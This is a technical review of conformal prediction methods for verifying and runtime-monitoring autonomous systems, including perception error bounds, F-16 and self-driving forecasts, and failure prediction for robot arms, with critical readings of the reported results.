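The simplest approach is to use one error bound for all states. That bound must cover the states where perception is worst, so the analysis assumes equally large errors everywhere else. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports the effect for a simulated car whose track is 1.8 units long. The widest reachable set measured 0.939 with one bound and 0.115 with separate bounds for seven well-chosen regions.

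The method has five steps:

1. Record runs under the final controller, with both the true state and the network's estimate at every time step.
2. Use some of the runs to divide the state space into M regions.
3. For each region and each remaining run, take as the score the largest error that occurred while the run was in that region.
4. Give each region a share δᵢ of the total failure probability δ, and compute its bound Cᵢ from the scores by the usual rank formula.
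5. In the reachability analysis, allow any error up to Cᵢ whenever the state is in region i.

Each run contributes one score per region, so correlation between errors within a run does not matter. By the union bound, the probability that the error exceeds the local bound at some point in a run is at most δ₁ + … + δ_M = δ.

Splitting δ among more regions moves each region's bound closer to the largest error recorded there. With 1,500 calibration runs, δ = 0.05 and a single region, 74 scores may lie above the bound. If δ is split equally among seven regions and every run visits every region, only nine scores may lie above each bound.

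Splitting δ over time steps would require many more runs. With 90 steps, each step would get 0.05/90, and a finite bound would need at least 1,799 runs. Lindemann and colleagues tried such a split on pedestrian forecasts over 20 steps, with a target of 95%. The bounds held in 99.4% of cases, so they were wider than necessary. When they instead scored each run by its largest scaled error at any step, the bounds held in 94.6% of cases.

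Geng and colleagues choose the regions with a genetic algorithm. It starts from 1,000 random partitions of the state space. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half, then recombines and mutates them. Comparing partitions by their reachable sets would be ideal, but each such computation takes many hours. The algorithm instead uses a faster criterion that favours small bounds in frequently visited regions and at early time steps, because looseness in early bounds has the most time to grow.

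The placement of the cuts matters as well as their number. When Waite and colleagues cut the track into equal pieces, the widest reachable set was 0.230 with four pieces and 0.520 with five.

Regions also complicate the reachability analysis. If a reachable set straddles a border between regions, the tool has to follow a separate branch for each side, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. Geng and colleagues therefore cap the number of branches. Above the cap, the algorithm groups branches whose sets have nearby centres and encloses each group in one larger set. This preserves the guarantee but makes the sets looser.

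### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must first back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. The perception network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image of 400 × 600 pixels. The controller is also a neural network, but its two hidden layers of 16 neurons make it small enough for exhaustive analysis. Waite and colleagues give the controller the car's true velocity, because a single image does not reveal speed.

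Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps each. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. The baseline, a 2024 method by Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues, gives each time step its own error bound and feeds these bounds into the same reachability tool. The table shows the results for equal shares of δ = 0.05, with the baseline's best result in the last row.

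| Error bounds | Total width of sets over 90 steps | Widest set | Computing time (hours) | Test runs within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116.4 | 95.1% |
| 3 regions | 6.072 | 0.203 | 100.1 | 95.3% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107.3 | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| One per time step | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |

Using seven regions reduces the total width by 21% compared with the baseline but takes about five times as long. With two or three regions, the baseline is better. Geng and colleagues also cite their method's higher test coverage, but the difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance with calibration and test sets of this size.

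They trained the perception network on sharp images at various contrast levels, then blurred the images in the recorded runs used for calibration and testing. They describe this as a test under distribution shift, but a shift between training and calibration only makes the bounds larger. The experiment does not test a shift between calibration and operation.

### A small racing car

In the other case study, a one-tenth-scale racing car takes a corner in a hallway. A network and a particle filter (an algorithm that tracks many guesses about the state) use 21 LiDAR readings to estimate the car's heading and distance from a reference path. The controller always steers 15° left or right, depending on the sign of the estimated error. The regions divide the hallway floor, and most of the perception error occurs near the corner. Geng and colleagues again used 4,000 runs, this time with 1,000 for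 choosing regions and 1,000 for calibration.

| Error bounds | Total area of sets (m²) | Smallest distance to a wall (cm) | Computing time (hours) | Test runs within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 regions | 2.596 | 16.55 | 225.7 | 97.1% |
| 9 regions | 2.456 | 20.95 | 212.5 | 97.5% |
| One per time step, tuned on 200 runs | 2.469 | 19.82 | 195.5 | 94.6% |
| One per time step, tuned on 300 runs | 2.479 | 19.99 | 198.0 | 94.7% |

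For the rows with regions, the genetic algorithm chose the cuts and the unequal shares of δ together. With nine regions, the car stays at least 20.95 cm from every wall for 50 steps (five seconds) with probability at least 0.95.

Geng and colleagues call their reachable sets significantly smaller in both case studies, but in this one the best total area is only 0.5% below the baseline's, and the gain in wall distance is about 1 cm. The throttle is fixed and all cars start within a metre of each other along the hallway, so the time step probably indicates fairly well whether a car is near the corner. Time-dependent bounds would then capture much of the same variation as position-dependent ones.

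Most branches in this study come from the controller. Whenever the range of possible estimates includes zero, the car could steer either way, and the tool must follow both. Capping branches at 25 reduced the computing time to 49 hours, but the verified wall distance fell to 9 cm. A cap of 100 took 109 hours and gave the full 20.95 cm. Higher caps made the total area slightly smaller and left the wall distance unchanged.

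### What the 95% covers

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that its probability is taken over the starting state, the perception errors and the draw of the calibration runs. An error exceeds its bound with probability at most 5%, and the analysis then does not show whether the run is safe. Many such runs will still be safe, because the reachable sets assume the worst combination of errors.

The exhaustive verification also depends on the equations being right. The racing car's equations assume that its tyres never slip, so the guarantee doesn't cover a car that skids.

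The Mountain Car runs used for calibration start anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, but Waite and colleagues computed the set sizes in their comparison for starts between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of that range. The later study's 200 slices of 0.0001 add up to the same width. As with the gusty flights, failures could be concentrated in the narrower range, affecting up to 25% of the runs that start there. Both studies also plot reachable sets for the full range.

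The calibration runs record how close the car came to the walls. An engineer could use that distance as the robustness value and certify it directly, as in the cart-pole study, without equations or 200 hours of computation. Waite and colleagues expect purely statistical sets to be looser because they ignore the dynamics, but neither study compares the two approaches. For a fixed controller and a fixed mix of starts, direct certification may well be better.

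Exhaustive verification covers every sequence of errors within the bounds, including sequences that no calibration run contained, and every starting state in the range for which the tool computed the sets. If the error sequences or starting states in operation differ from those in calibration, the deduction still holds as long as the errors stay within their bounds. The engineer then has to defend a claim about one component's errors, rather than the broader claim that future runs resemble past ones in every way.

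### Why perception data depend on the controller

Even that narrower claim is hard to establish for a new controller. A camera's images depend on where the machine is, which depends on the controller's earlier decisions. Lindemann and colleagues describe the circularity that results when an engineer calibrates an error bound and then designs a controller that relies on it. The new controller visits different states, where the errors may be larger, so the bound may no longer be valid. The problem is most pressing when the error bound is built into the control design, as *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (Yang, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) does.

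Geng and colleagues avoid this circularity by fixing the controller first and recording all the runs under it. Dividing the state space into regions would only partly help if the controller changed, because each region's bound describes the largest error on the paths the old controller took there, during the time it spent there. A new controller that stays twice as long has more opportunities for a large error. Waite and colleagues leave data from a different controller to future work, though methods for such shifts exist. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a calibration technique designed to withstand changes in the states a robot visits.

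### Calibrating on a grid

Another solution is to calibrate at chosen states instead of along recorded runs. For systems with linear dynamics, *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2020) combined dense sampling of the state space with smoothness assumptions. Lindemann and colleagues later presented a conformal version.

The engineer lays a grid over the state space so that every state z is within a distance ε of some grid point zⱼ. At each grid point, they take K measurements with fresh sensor noise, use the estimation error as the score, and compute a bound Cⱼ. The state is fixed in advance, so the controller does not influence these scores.

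Extending the bounds to states between grid points requires two Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If the state moves by a distance d, the sensor output may change by at most L_p·d. If the sensor output changes by d, the estimate may change by at most L_ẑ·d. Moving from zⱼ to z therefore changes the estimate by at most L_p·L_ẑ·ε, and the true state itself changes by at most ε. For any fixed state, with probability at least 1−δ,

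estimation error ≤ maxⱼ Cⱼ + (L_p·L_ẑ + 1)·ε

Using the largest Cⱼ again gives one loose bound for all states. The same derivation works with the Cⱼ of the nearest grid point, so a reachability analysis could use a different bound in each region.

The Lipschitz assumptions are hard for real sensors to satisfy. Geng and colleagues note that a small change in the racing car's position can greatly change a LiDAR scan. For example, a laser beam that just misses a corner hits a wall much farther away. L_p is then very large or does not exist, and the bound is useless unless ε is tiny.

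The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. If ε is 5% of the range in each dimension, and the distance between two states is their largest difference in any coordinate, ten points per dimension are enough. At δ = 0.05, each grid point needs at least 19 measurements.

| Dimensions | Grid points | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 190 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,900 |
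| 4 | 10,000 | 190,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 19 million |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 19 trillion |

Six dimensions are enough to describe a drone's position and orientation. In a room 10 m wide, a spacing this coarse would add more than half a metre to the error bound, and halving ε multiplies the number of grid points by 64. These figures are also for a single time step, and covering a 90-step run with the union bound would require at least 1,799 measurements at each grid point instead of 19.

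Both approaches need the true state for every calibration measurement. Lindemann and colleagues consider this a serious practical limitation and suggest obtaining the true state from precise state estimates or photorealistic simulators.

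## Predicting during flight whether an F-16 will violate its specification

The cart-pole certificate and the racing-car guarantee were both established before the machine moved. A predictive monitor instead checks each run while it is happening, using a forecast of the remaining states. Earlier monitors already used neural forecasters, but their predictions had no guarantee unless the engineer knew the system exactly or made strong assumptions about the forecaster. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for either by calibrating the forecasts with conformal prediction.

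Their paper and the later survey by Lindemann and colleagues test the monitor on a simulated F-16, a common verification benchmark with 16 state variables and highly nonlinear dynamics.

### Calibrating the predicted robustness value

In the survey's experiment, a flight lasts 150 time steps. The aircraft must always stay at 100 ft or higher, and whenever it is below 300 ft its speed must be at most 650 ft/s. The robustness value is

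ρ = minₜ min(altitudeₜ − 100, max(altitudeₜ − 300, 650 − speedₜ))

The inner maximum encodes the speed rule, which requires the aircraft at each step to be either at 300 ft or higher or slow enough. Flights start at an altitude of about 1,000 ft (standard deviation 10 ft) and a speed of about 650 ft/s (standard deviation 5 ft/s). The probability in the guarantee is over the starting conditions of both the calibration flights and the new flight. Flights with shifted starting conditions need a larger bound.

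The monitor makes its prediction at step 80, with 70 steps left. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network for sequences, forecasts those 70 steps from the observed ones. The direct method, as Lindemann and colleagues call it, then treats the forecast the same way the altitude monitor with the 35 ft threshold did. Each calibration flight's score is the forecast's robustness value minus the true one. With 700 calibration flights and δ = 0.05, C is the 666th smallest score. A flight passes if its lower bound, the forecast's robustness value minus C, is above zero.

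The bound held in 93.4% of 500 repetitions, each with fresh calibration flights. The theoretical figure is 666/701, or 95.0%, and the standard error is about one percentage point, so a shortfall this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The survey also reports each bound's coverage on 200 test flights. These values centre on 95%, so the shortfall is probably due to chance.

The 2023 theorem states that if the forecast's robustness value exceeds C, the flight satisfies its specification with probability at least 1−δ. However, as with an offline certificate, the proof limits only the probability that a flight both passes this check and violates the specification. Among flights that pass, the violation rate could be as high as δ divided by the share that pass. If a quarter of flights pass at δ = 0.05, up to 20% of those could violate the specification.

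The same paper also suggests searching for the smallest δ at which the current flight still passes. That value is one plus the number of calibration scores at or above the forecast's robustness value, divided by K+1. If six of 700 scores are that large, the value is 7/701, or about 0.01. At most one flight in 100 will both get a value of 0.01 or less and go on to violate the specification. The value is therefore useful for ranking flights by risk, but it is not the probability that this particular flight will fail.

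The forecaster predicts states and does not depend on the specification. If the required altitude changes from 100 ft to 150 ft, the engineer keeps the same network and recomputes the scores from the same calibration flights. A network trained to predict the outcome for one specification would have to be retrained.

### Regions around the future states

The direct method returns a single number, which does not show when or how the flight might fail. The indirect method first computes a bound C_τ on the distance between the forecast and the true state at each future step τ. It then computes the worst robustness value that any states within these bounds could produce.

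Take the rule "always stay above 100 ft" again, with three steps to go:

| Future step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast altitude (ft) | 210 | 140 | 180 |
| Bound on the forecast error (ft) | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| Lowest altitude in the region (ft) | 200 | 115 | 135 |
| Margin above 100 ft | 100 | 15 | 35 |

The worst-case robustness value is 15, so the flight passes. The table also shows that the second step is the critical one. If the error bound at the third step were 90 ft, the lowest altitude there would be 90 ft, and the engineer would know that uncertainty about that step caused the alarm. A planner could use this to change the route.

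For a more complicated condition, finding the worst state in a region can be a hard optimisation problem. If the condition's margin has a Lipschitz constant L, the monitor can instead use a simpler lower bound, the margin at the forecast state minus L·C_τ. For a rule about keeping a distance from an obstacle, L is 1. For steps it has already observed, the monitor uses the actual margins. It then combines all these values using the usual rules for "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". "Not" would turn a lower bound into an upper one, so the engineer first rewrites the specification without it. The formula for the F-16's speed rule is already in this form.

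The survey calls the direct method "accurate" and the indirect one "interpretable", and its F-16 results fit those names. The indirect bound held in far more than 95% of flights and was further below the true robustness values than the direct bound. This is partly because the indirect method's prediction regions must cover every forecast error, including those from overly pessimistic forecasts and those at harmless moments. A forecast that is 60 ft off while the aircraft is at 900 ft may not affect ρ, in which case it doesn't change the direct score.

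The worst-case calculation makes the prediction even more conservative. Suppose the forecast is 310 ft and 655 ft/s, and the region is a circle of radius 12. The aircraft could be as low as 298 ft or as fast as 667 ft/s, and the method combines both extremes even though no point in the circle has both. It also assumes the worst possible error at every time step, which would rarely happen in a real flight.

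### Why the regions must hold together

The indirect method requires all its regions to hold in the same flight, just as the perception bounds had to hold for a whole run. The 2023 paper splits the failure probability equally among the future steps. With 70 steps and δ = 0.05, each step gets 0.05/70, so a finite bound requires at least 1,399 calibration flights. The survey's 700 flights would be enough for at most 35 steps, so the survey instead uses one score per flight, the largest forecast error at any future step. With this score, 19 flights are enough for a finite bound, regardless of the number of steps.

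Errors usually grow with the length of the forecast, so the largest unscaled error would mostly come from the last few steps and make the early regions too large. The survey therefore divides the error at each step by the largest error seen at that step in a separate set of runs, which can be the training runs but not the calibration runs. If those largest errors are 5 ft at the first step and 60 ft at the last, and the calibrated bound on the scaled score is 1.2, the regions have radii of 6 ft and 72 ft.

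An optimiser can also choose the factors to make the regions as small as possible. In the survey's pedestrian example, this took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.0002 and gave smaller regions with the same coverage.

The survey's F-16 test used a single score, so splitting δ cannot be why its indirect bound was so cautious. The 2023 test had both sources of caution. The aircraft performs an automatic manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground, starting from random values of ten quantities such as altitude, airspeed and roll. At step 230, the monitor predicts whether the aircraft will stay above 750 m for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. Splitting δ over 200 steps requires at least 3,999 calibration flights. Lindemann and colleagues had 5,680, few enough that each region's radius was the largest error recorded at that step.

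The direct bound held in 96 of the 100 test flights. With either method, none of the 100 flights passed the check and then violated the specification. That result alone doesn't show the monitor is useful, since a monitor that passed no flights would achieve it too.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) measures how conservative each approach is. A simulated robot crosses the paths of three pedestrians, and the monitor judges from overhead images whether the robot has kept clear of obstacles ahead over the last few steps. The monitor's uncertainty comes from estimating distances in images rather than from forecasting, but it still has to combine errors from several steps, as a forecasting monitor does. The table compares splitting the failure probability over the steps, calibrating the largest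 error over the steps, and predicting and calibrating the combined robustness value. Each cell gives the margin that the monitor subtracts, followed by the share of time steps that it certifies as safe. The robot was actually safe at nearly every step.

| Steps looked back | Split failure probability | Largest error | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 (86.7%) | 0.21 (98.6%) | 0.33 (98.9%) |
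| 4 | 3.76 (55.9%) | 0.38 (95.8%) | 0.39 (96.7%) |
| 16 | 6.68 (36.2%) | 2.25 (60.0%) | 0.56 (87.4%) |

Over short periods, calibrating the largest error and calibrating the combined value give similar results, with the largest error having the smaller margin at one step. Over 16 steps, calibrating the combined value is clearly better. Splitting the failure probability is much worse throughout, though this may be partly because it uses two-sided error bounds while the other approaches use one-sided ones.

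### A self-driving car with 200 calibration runs

The other 2023 experiment shows the effect of scarce data. Two neural network controllers each steer a car through a long 180-degree left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. One controller learned by imitating expert driving. The other learned a control barrier function from expert demonstrations and uses it to keep the car within a safe set of states. Each run has a random starting position and random noise on the controls. An earlier offline study had found that some runs violate the specification.

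CARLA runs in real time, so collecting data is slow. Lindemann and colleagues had 1,000 runs per controller and used 700 for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. With 200 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, splitting the failure probability across future steps works for at most ten steps, so they tested only the direct method.

They used the same forecaster for two specifications. The lane rule requires the car to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre after the first ten seconds. The recovery rule requires that, whenever the car is 1.25 or more from the centre, it begins within five seconds a five-second period in which it stays within 1.25 of the centre.

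| Controller | Rule | Bound held (of 100 runs) | Passed, then violated the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Lane | 95 | 1 |
| Barrier function | Lane | 95 | 0 |
| Imitation | Recovery | 98 | 1 |
| Barrier function | Recovery | 92 | 2 |

Each row tests a single calibration set, so some scatter around 95 is expected. The coverage of a bound from 200 runs varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and estimating that coverage from only 100 test runs adds an error with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The result of 92 is well within that range.

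For the lane rule, C was smaller under the barrier-function controller. This controller keeps the car's distance from the centre steadier, which probably makes the car easier to forecast. A monitor's usefulness therefore depends partly on the controller. An erratic controller leads to larger forecast errors and a larger C, so the monitor raises more false alarms.

### One check or a check at every step

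The survey calibrated its F-16 bound for a single check at step 80. If the engineer adds a second bound for step 90 and each holds in 95% of flights, both may hold in as few as 90% of flights.

Hoxha and colleagues compare two ways to calibrate a monitor that runs continuously. In random-time calibration, they use the score at one randomly chosen time step from each calibration run, and the guarantee applies to a randomly chosen step of a new run. In episodewise calibration, they use the largest score from each calibration run, so the bound holds at every step of a new run at once.

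With the failure probability set to 0.10, random-time calibration allows the bound to fail at 10% of steps on average. That is almost nine steps in a recording of 88, and every run could have that many failures. Episodewise calibration allows at most 10% of runs to contain any failure. The table shows the tradeoff of this stronger guarantee for the monitor that calibrates the combined value. The driving data come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings that the researchers rendered as overhead images.

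| Data | Steps looked back | Margin, random time | Certified safe | Margin, episodewise | Certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crossing | 1 | 0.33 | 98.9% | 5.78 | 54.2% |
| Robot crossing | 16 | 0.56 | 87.4% | 5.61 | 36.5% |
| Waymo | 1 | 0.81 | 98.1% | 5.96 | 70.7% |
| Waymo | 16 | 1.91 | 85.5% | 8.78 | 40.7% |

The margin grows so much because one bad estimate anywhere in a run now determines that run's score. This also changes which monitor is best on the Waymo data. The monitor that calibrates errors at individual steps has an episodewise margin of 4.27 whether it looks back one step or 16, because the largest error in the whole run already covers all of those steps. It certifies 78.8% of steps when looking back one step and 65.5% when looking back 16.

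The same approach would work for the F-16. The engineer would forecast each calibration flight from every step at which the monitor will run. The flight's score would be the largest amount by which any of these forecasts was too optimistic. Forecasts made early in a flight are usually the least accurate, so the scores would need scaling, as the regions did.

If the pilot aborts at the first alarm and never resumes, the bound for a single step is enough to limit missed violations. A violation is missed only if the monitor raises no alarm at any check, including the one at step 80. If the violation comes after step 80, the bound at that step must have failed, which happens with probability at most δ. The single-step bound is not enough if a later all-clear can cancel an earlier alarm, because the pilot then relies on the most recent verdict.

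### Easy flights and hard ones

The forecast depends on what the monitor has observed of the current flight, but the failure probability does not. According to a footnote in the 2023 paper, its probabilities are unconditional, so failures can be more frequent in some group of flights than the overall probability indicates, as they were in the gusty flights despite the 90% average.

Suppose that by step 80 a pilot can see whether the aircraft is in a shallow dive or a steep one. Out of 1,000 flights, 900 are shallow dives, which the network forecasts well, and the bound holds in all of them. The bound holds in only 50 of the 100 steep dives. Overall it holds in 950 flights, exactly 95%, but a pilot who sees that the dive is steep has a bound that is as likely to fail as to hold. A warning matters most in a steep dive, and all 50 failures could be flights that passed the check and then broke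 the altitude limit.

If the engineer can name the groups in advance, they can fix this by calibrating each one separately. About 70 of 700 calibration flights would be steep dives, more than the 19 needed for a finite bound at δ = 0.05. The bound for steep dives would be larger, so more steep dives would trigger an alarm. The engineer cannot calibrate separately for every possible flight history, because there are infinitely many and almost none occurs twice.

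The Waymo results contain a real example of this averaging. One requirement held at 96% of time steps. Under random-time calibration, the monitor that calibrates the combined value met its 90% coverage target, and 98.5% of its safe verdicts were correct. But it also certified 31.9% of the violating steps as safe. Violations were rare enough that these errors barely affected the average. Under episodewise calibration, the monitor made no false certifications but certified only 52% of steps.

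### Predicting a range of robustness values

The direct method subtracts the same C from every forecast, so it is too cautious in shallow dives and not cautious enough in steep ones. Quantitative predictive monitoring, which Francesca Cairoli and others developed at the same time as the 2023 monitor, lets the uncertainty vary with the state. *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* (Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version.

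The method samples many states, simulates several runs from each and computes each run's robustness value. A neural network then learns to predict quantiles of the robustness value from the current state. For a failure probability of 0.1, it predicts the 5th and 95th percentiles, which form an interval. In calibration, a run's score is the distance from its actual value to the nearest end of its interval, counted as negative if the value falls inside. The monitor widens every interval by the calibrated bound C at both ends. If the network's intervals are too wide, C can be negative and the intervals shrink.

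Suppose C is 5. A shallow dive might have a predicted interval of 60 to 80, which widens to 55 to 85, so the monitor predicts that the flight will satisfy its specification. A steep dive might have a predicted interval of −20 to 90, which widens to −25 to 95. The verdict is then uncertain because the interval includes zero. If the whole widened interval were below zero, the monitor would predict a violation.

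This method requires a new network for each specification, although monitors for two specifications can be combined with "and" or "or" without retraining. It also uses much more data. The calibration sets contain 50,000 to 200,000 points, and Cairoli and colleagues calculate that with 50,000 points the actual coverage lies between 0.896 and 0.903 with 99% confidence. That calculation assumes the points are independent, but several simulated runs share each starting state, so the true range is probably wider.

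Varying the width should make coverage more even, but the guarantee still holds only on average, so coverage can still be too low for steep dives if the network predicts them poorly. Cairoli and colleagues therefore add a localised version, which gives calibration points more weight the closer they are to the current state. The weighting breaks exchangeability, so the method also adjusts the quantile level to preserve the overall guarantee. Coverage is then approximately valid near the current state. The engineer has to choose how to measure closeness, and each new state requires a new calculation over the calibration set.

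The method also calibrates satisfying and violating runs separately. The interval then contains the true robustness value in at least 90% of the runs that will violate the specification, so the monitor wrongly predicts success in at most 10% of them. A finite bound requires at least nine violating calibration runs. If the system violates the specification in 1% of runs, the engineer needs about 900 calibration runs to collect nine violations.

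### Several possible futures

A car approaching a junction might turn left, turn right or go straight. A forecaster that predicts the average future could blend the two turns into a path no car would take, so its errors would be large whatever the car did. A monitor that predicts quantiles handles this better, but if right turns are illegal and left turns are safe, its interval runs from clearly violating the specification to clearly satisfying it, which is little help in judging either turn.

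*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that computes a separate robustness interval for each kind of future. A diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into realistic samples, produces many possible futures from the current state. A classifier sorts them into modes such as "left" and "right". For each mode, the monitor takes quantiles of the robustness values and calibrates them on runs of that mode only. If the specification changes, the monitor must be recalibrated, but the diffusion model stays the same.

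They compare the total width of these intervals with that of a single interval for all modes, at a target coverage of 90%:

| Simulated task | Single interval | Separate intervals | Lowest coverage of any mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with three resting levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 89.9% |
| Junction, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 95.3% |
| Junction, distance to another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 86.6% |
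| Junction, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 92.6% |
| Room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2% |

Separate intervals are about half as wide when the modes lead to clearly different robustness values. They don't help with the distance to the other car, where every mode was safe in the test set. Cairoli and colleagues report that every mode meets the target, but in their figures some modes fall a few points below 90%. This could be chance, since there were only 200 test states per task.

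Each guarantee applies only to runs that turn out to follow its mode. This is useful when a car is choosing its own manoeuvre, because it can compare the intervals for going left and going right before it chooses. It is less useful for predicting another driver, whose choice is unknown. The monitor then has to use all the intervals together, and a single dangerous mode makes the verdict uncertain.

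Rare modes are the main difficulty. In the room with obstacles, the agent seldom takes two of its four routes, so the diffusion model produces few examples of them. Some of the intervals for these routes become infinite, and the monitor then has no useful bound.

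## False alarms and missed failures: monitors for robot arms and flight tests

A monitor can raise a false alarm in a run that would have gone well or miss a failure in a run that goes wrong. The F-16 monitor's guarantee limits the share of all flights that both pass the check and violate the specification, but it doesn't limit either error separately. An engineer has to calibrate on successful runs to limit false alarms alone, and on failed runs to limit missed failures alone.

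### One score, two calibration sets

Suppose a monitor computes an uncertainty score throughout each run of a robot arm, and an engineer records the highest score in each of 19 successful and nine failed runs:

| Outcome | Highest score in each run |
|---|---|
| Success | 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 23, 25, 26, 28, 30, 33, 38, 44 |
| Failure | 22, 29, 35, 41, 47, 52, 60, 66, 71 |

With δ = 0.1, calibrating on the 19 successful runs sets the threshold at their 18th smallest score, which is 38. A new successful run scores above 38 with probability at most 0.1. The calculation doesn't use the nine failed runs, and three of them score below 38, so the monitor would miss those three.

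Calibrating on the failures means choosing a threshold that few failures score below. The lowest score among the nine calibration failures is 22. A new failure is equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks when ranked with these nine, so it scores below 22 with probability at most 0.1. A monitor that raises an alarm at 22 or more therefore misses at most 10% of failures, but it also raises false alarms on eight of the 19 successful runs.

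| Calibrated on | Alarm if the score is | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 successes | above 38 | at most 10%, guaranteed | 3 of 9, measured |
| 9 failures | 22 or more | 8 of 19, measured | at most 10%, guaranteed |

The measured rates are only estimates. With three misses in nine failures, the true miss rate could be as high as about 66%, at 95% confidence.

Either guarantee would hold even for a useless score, so a score's quality can be judged only by the error rate that is not guaranteed. If the monitor drew its score at random, calibrating on successes would limit false alarms to 10%, but the monitor would detect only about 10% of failures. Calibrating on failures would limit missed failures to 10%, but about 90% of successful runs would trigger a false alarm.

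An engineer with data from both successful and failed runs can use both thresholds. A run that scores below 22 passes, one that scores above 38 triggers an alarm, and anything in between is undecided. A better scoring method would shrink the undecided range, and if all the failures scored well above the successes, a single threshold could satisfy both guarantees.

### Novelty and indecision in a robot arm

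Many robot arms now learn by imitation. A generative model, trained on human demonstrations, takes camera images and produces a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first few movements, and then the model generates a new chunk. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor for such policies. A run counts as failed if the robot does not complete its task within a time limit.

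The FIPER monitor checks for two warning signs of failure, unfamiliar images and uncertainty in the robot's choice of its next action. It needs no data from failed runs. Causing failures to collect such data can damage the robot and its surroundings, and no collection of failures would cover every way a task can go wrong.

The monitor measures how unfamiliar a scene is by comparing the outputs of two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first one's output on images from successful runs. Their outputs are close on scenes like those in training, so a large difference indicates an unfamiliar scene. Both networks take the policy's encoding of the image as input, so they respond mostly to changes that affect the policy.

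Novelty alone is a poor reason to raise an alarm because a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene. One novelty detector that Römer and colleagues tested raised an alarm in 76% of successful runs.

FIPER measures indecision by sampling many action chunks for the same image, sorting them into small bins and computing the entropy, which measures how evenly the samples spread over the bins. Variance would be misleading because it can be higher when the robot has clear options than when it has no clear plan. Suppose half of eight samples move the gripper 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half 10 cm to the right. The robot has two clear options, yet the variance is 100 cm². The entropy is only 1 bit because the samples fill two bins equally. If the samples instead end at −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 cm, the robot has no clear plan and some of the movements would hit the obstacle. The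 variance falls to 21 cm², but the entropy rises to 3 bits because each sample falls in its own bin.

The monitor adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. The window matters because failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones. If scores were added up from the start of a run, the total would grow with the run's length, and the monitor would tend to detect failures late, because of how long they had lasted.

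A monitor that requires both signs can miss a robot that confidently does the wrong thing in a familiar scene, because there is little indecision and no novelty to detect. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, treats erratic behaviour and lack of progress as separate kinds of failure, and uses a vision-language model to detect lack of progress.

### A threshold that changes during the task

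Even a successful run has moments of higher uncertainty, such as the grasp. A constant threshold has to be high enough for the most uncertain moment, which makes it too high for the others. Römer and colleagues therefore use a conformal band, a threshold that varies over time with the uncertainty typical of a successful run.

The method splits the successful calibration runs into two parts. It uses the first part to compute the average score at each time step. For each run in the second part, it records the largest scaled excess over that average at any step. Conformal prediction uses these numbers to set how far the threshold sits above the average. Because each number is the maximum over a whole run, the guarantee covers the whole run.

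| Stage | Approach | Grasp | Lift | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of successful runs | 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Threshold with a calibrated excess of 3 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

In this example a score of 10 during the approach triggers an alarm. With a constant threshold of 12, it would not.

By the theorem in the FIPER paper, a new successful run from the same distribution triggers an alarm at any step with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds for each of the two bands. A false alarm requires both scores to exceed their thresholds, so it is no more likely than one of them doing so. Römer and colleagues note that the result concerns recognising successes, and that a similar result for failures would require failure data.

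### FIPER on five tasks

They tested the monitor on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair to a target position). To provoke failures, they changed the objects or starting positions. They used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The table gives averages over the five tasks and over ten values of δ from 0.01 to 0.10. An alarm time of 0.30 means that, on average, the alarms for detected failures came after 30% of the maximum run length.

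| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Both scores | Separate quantile at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either score | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
| Either score | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

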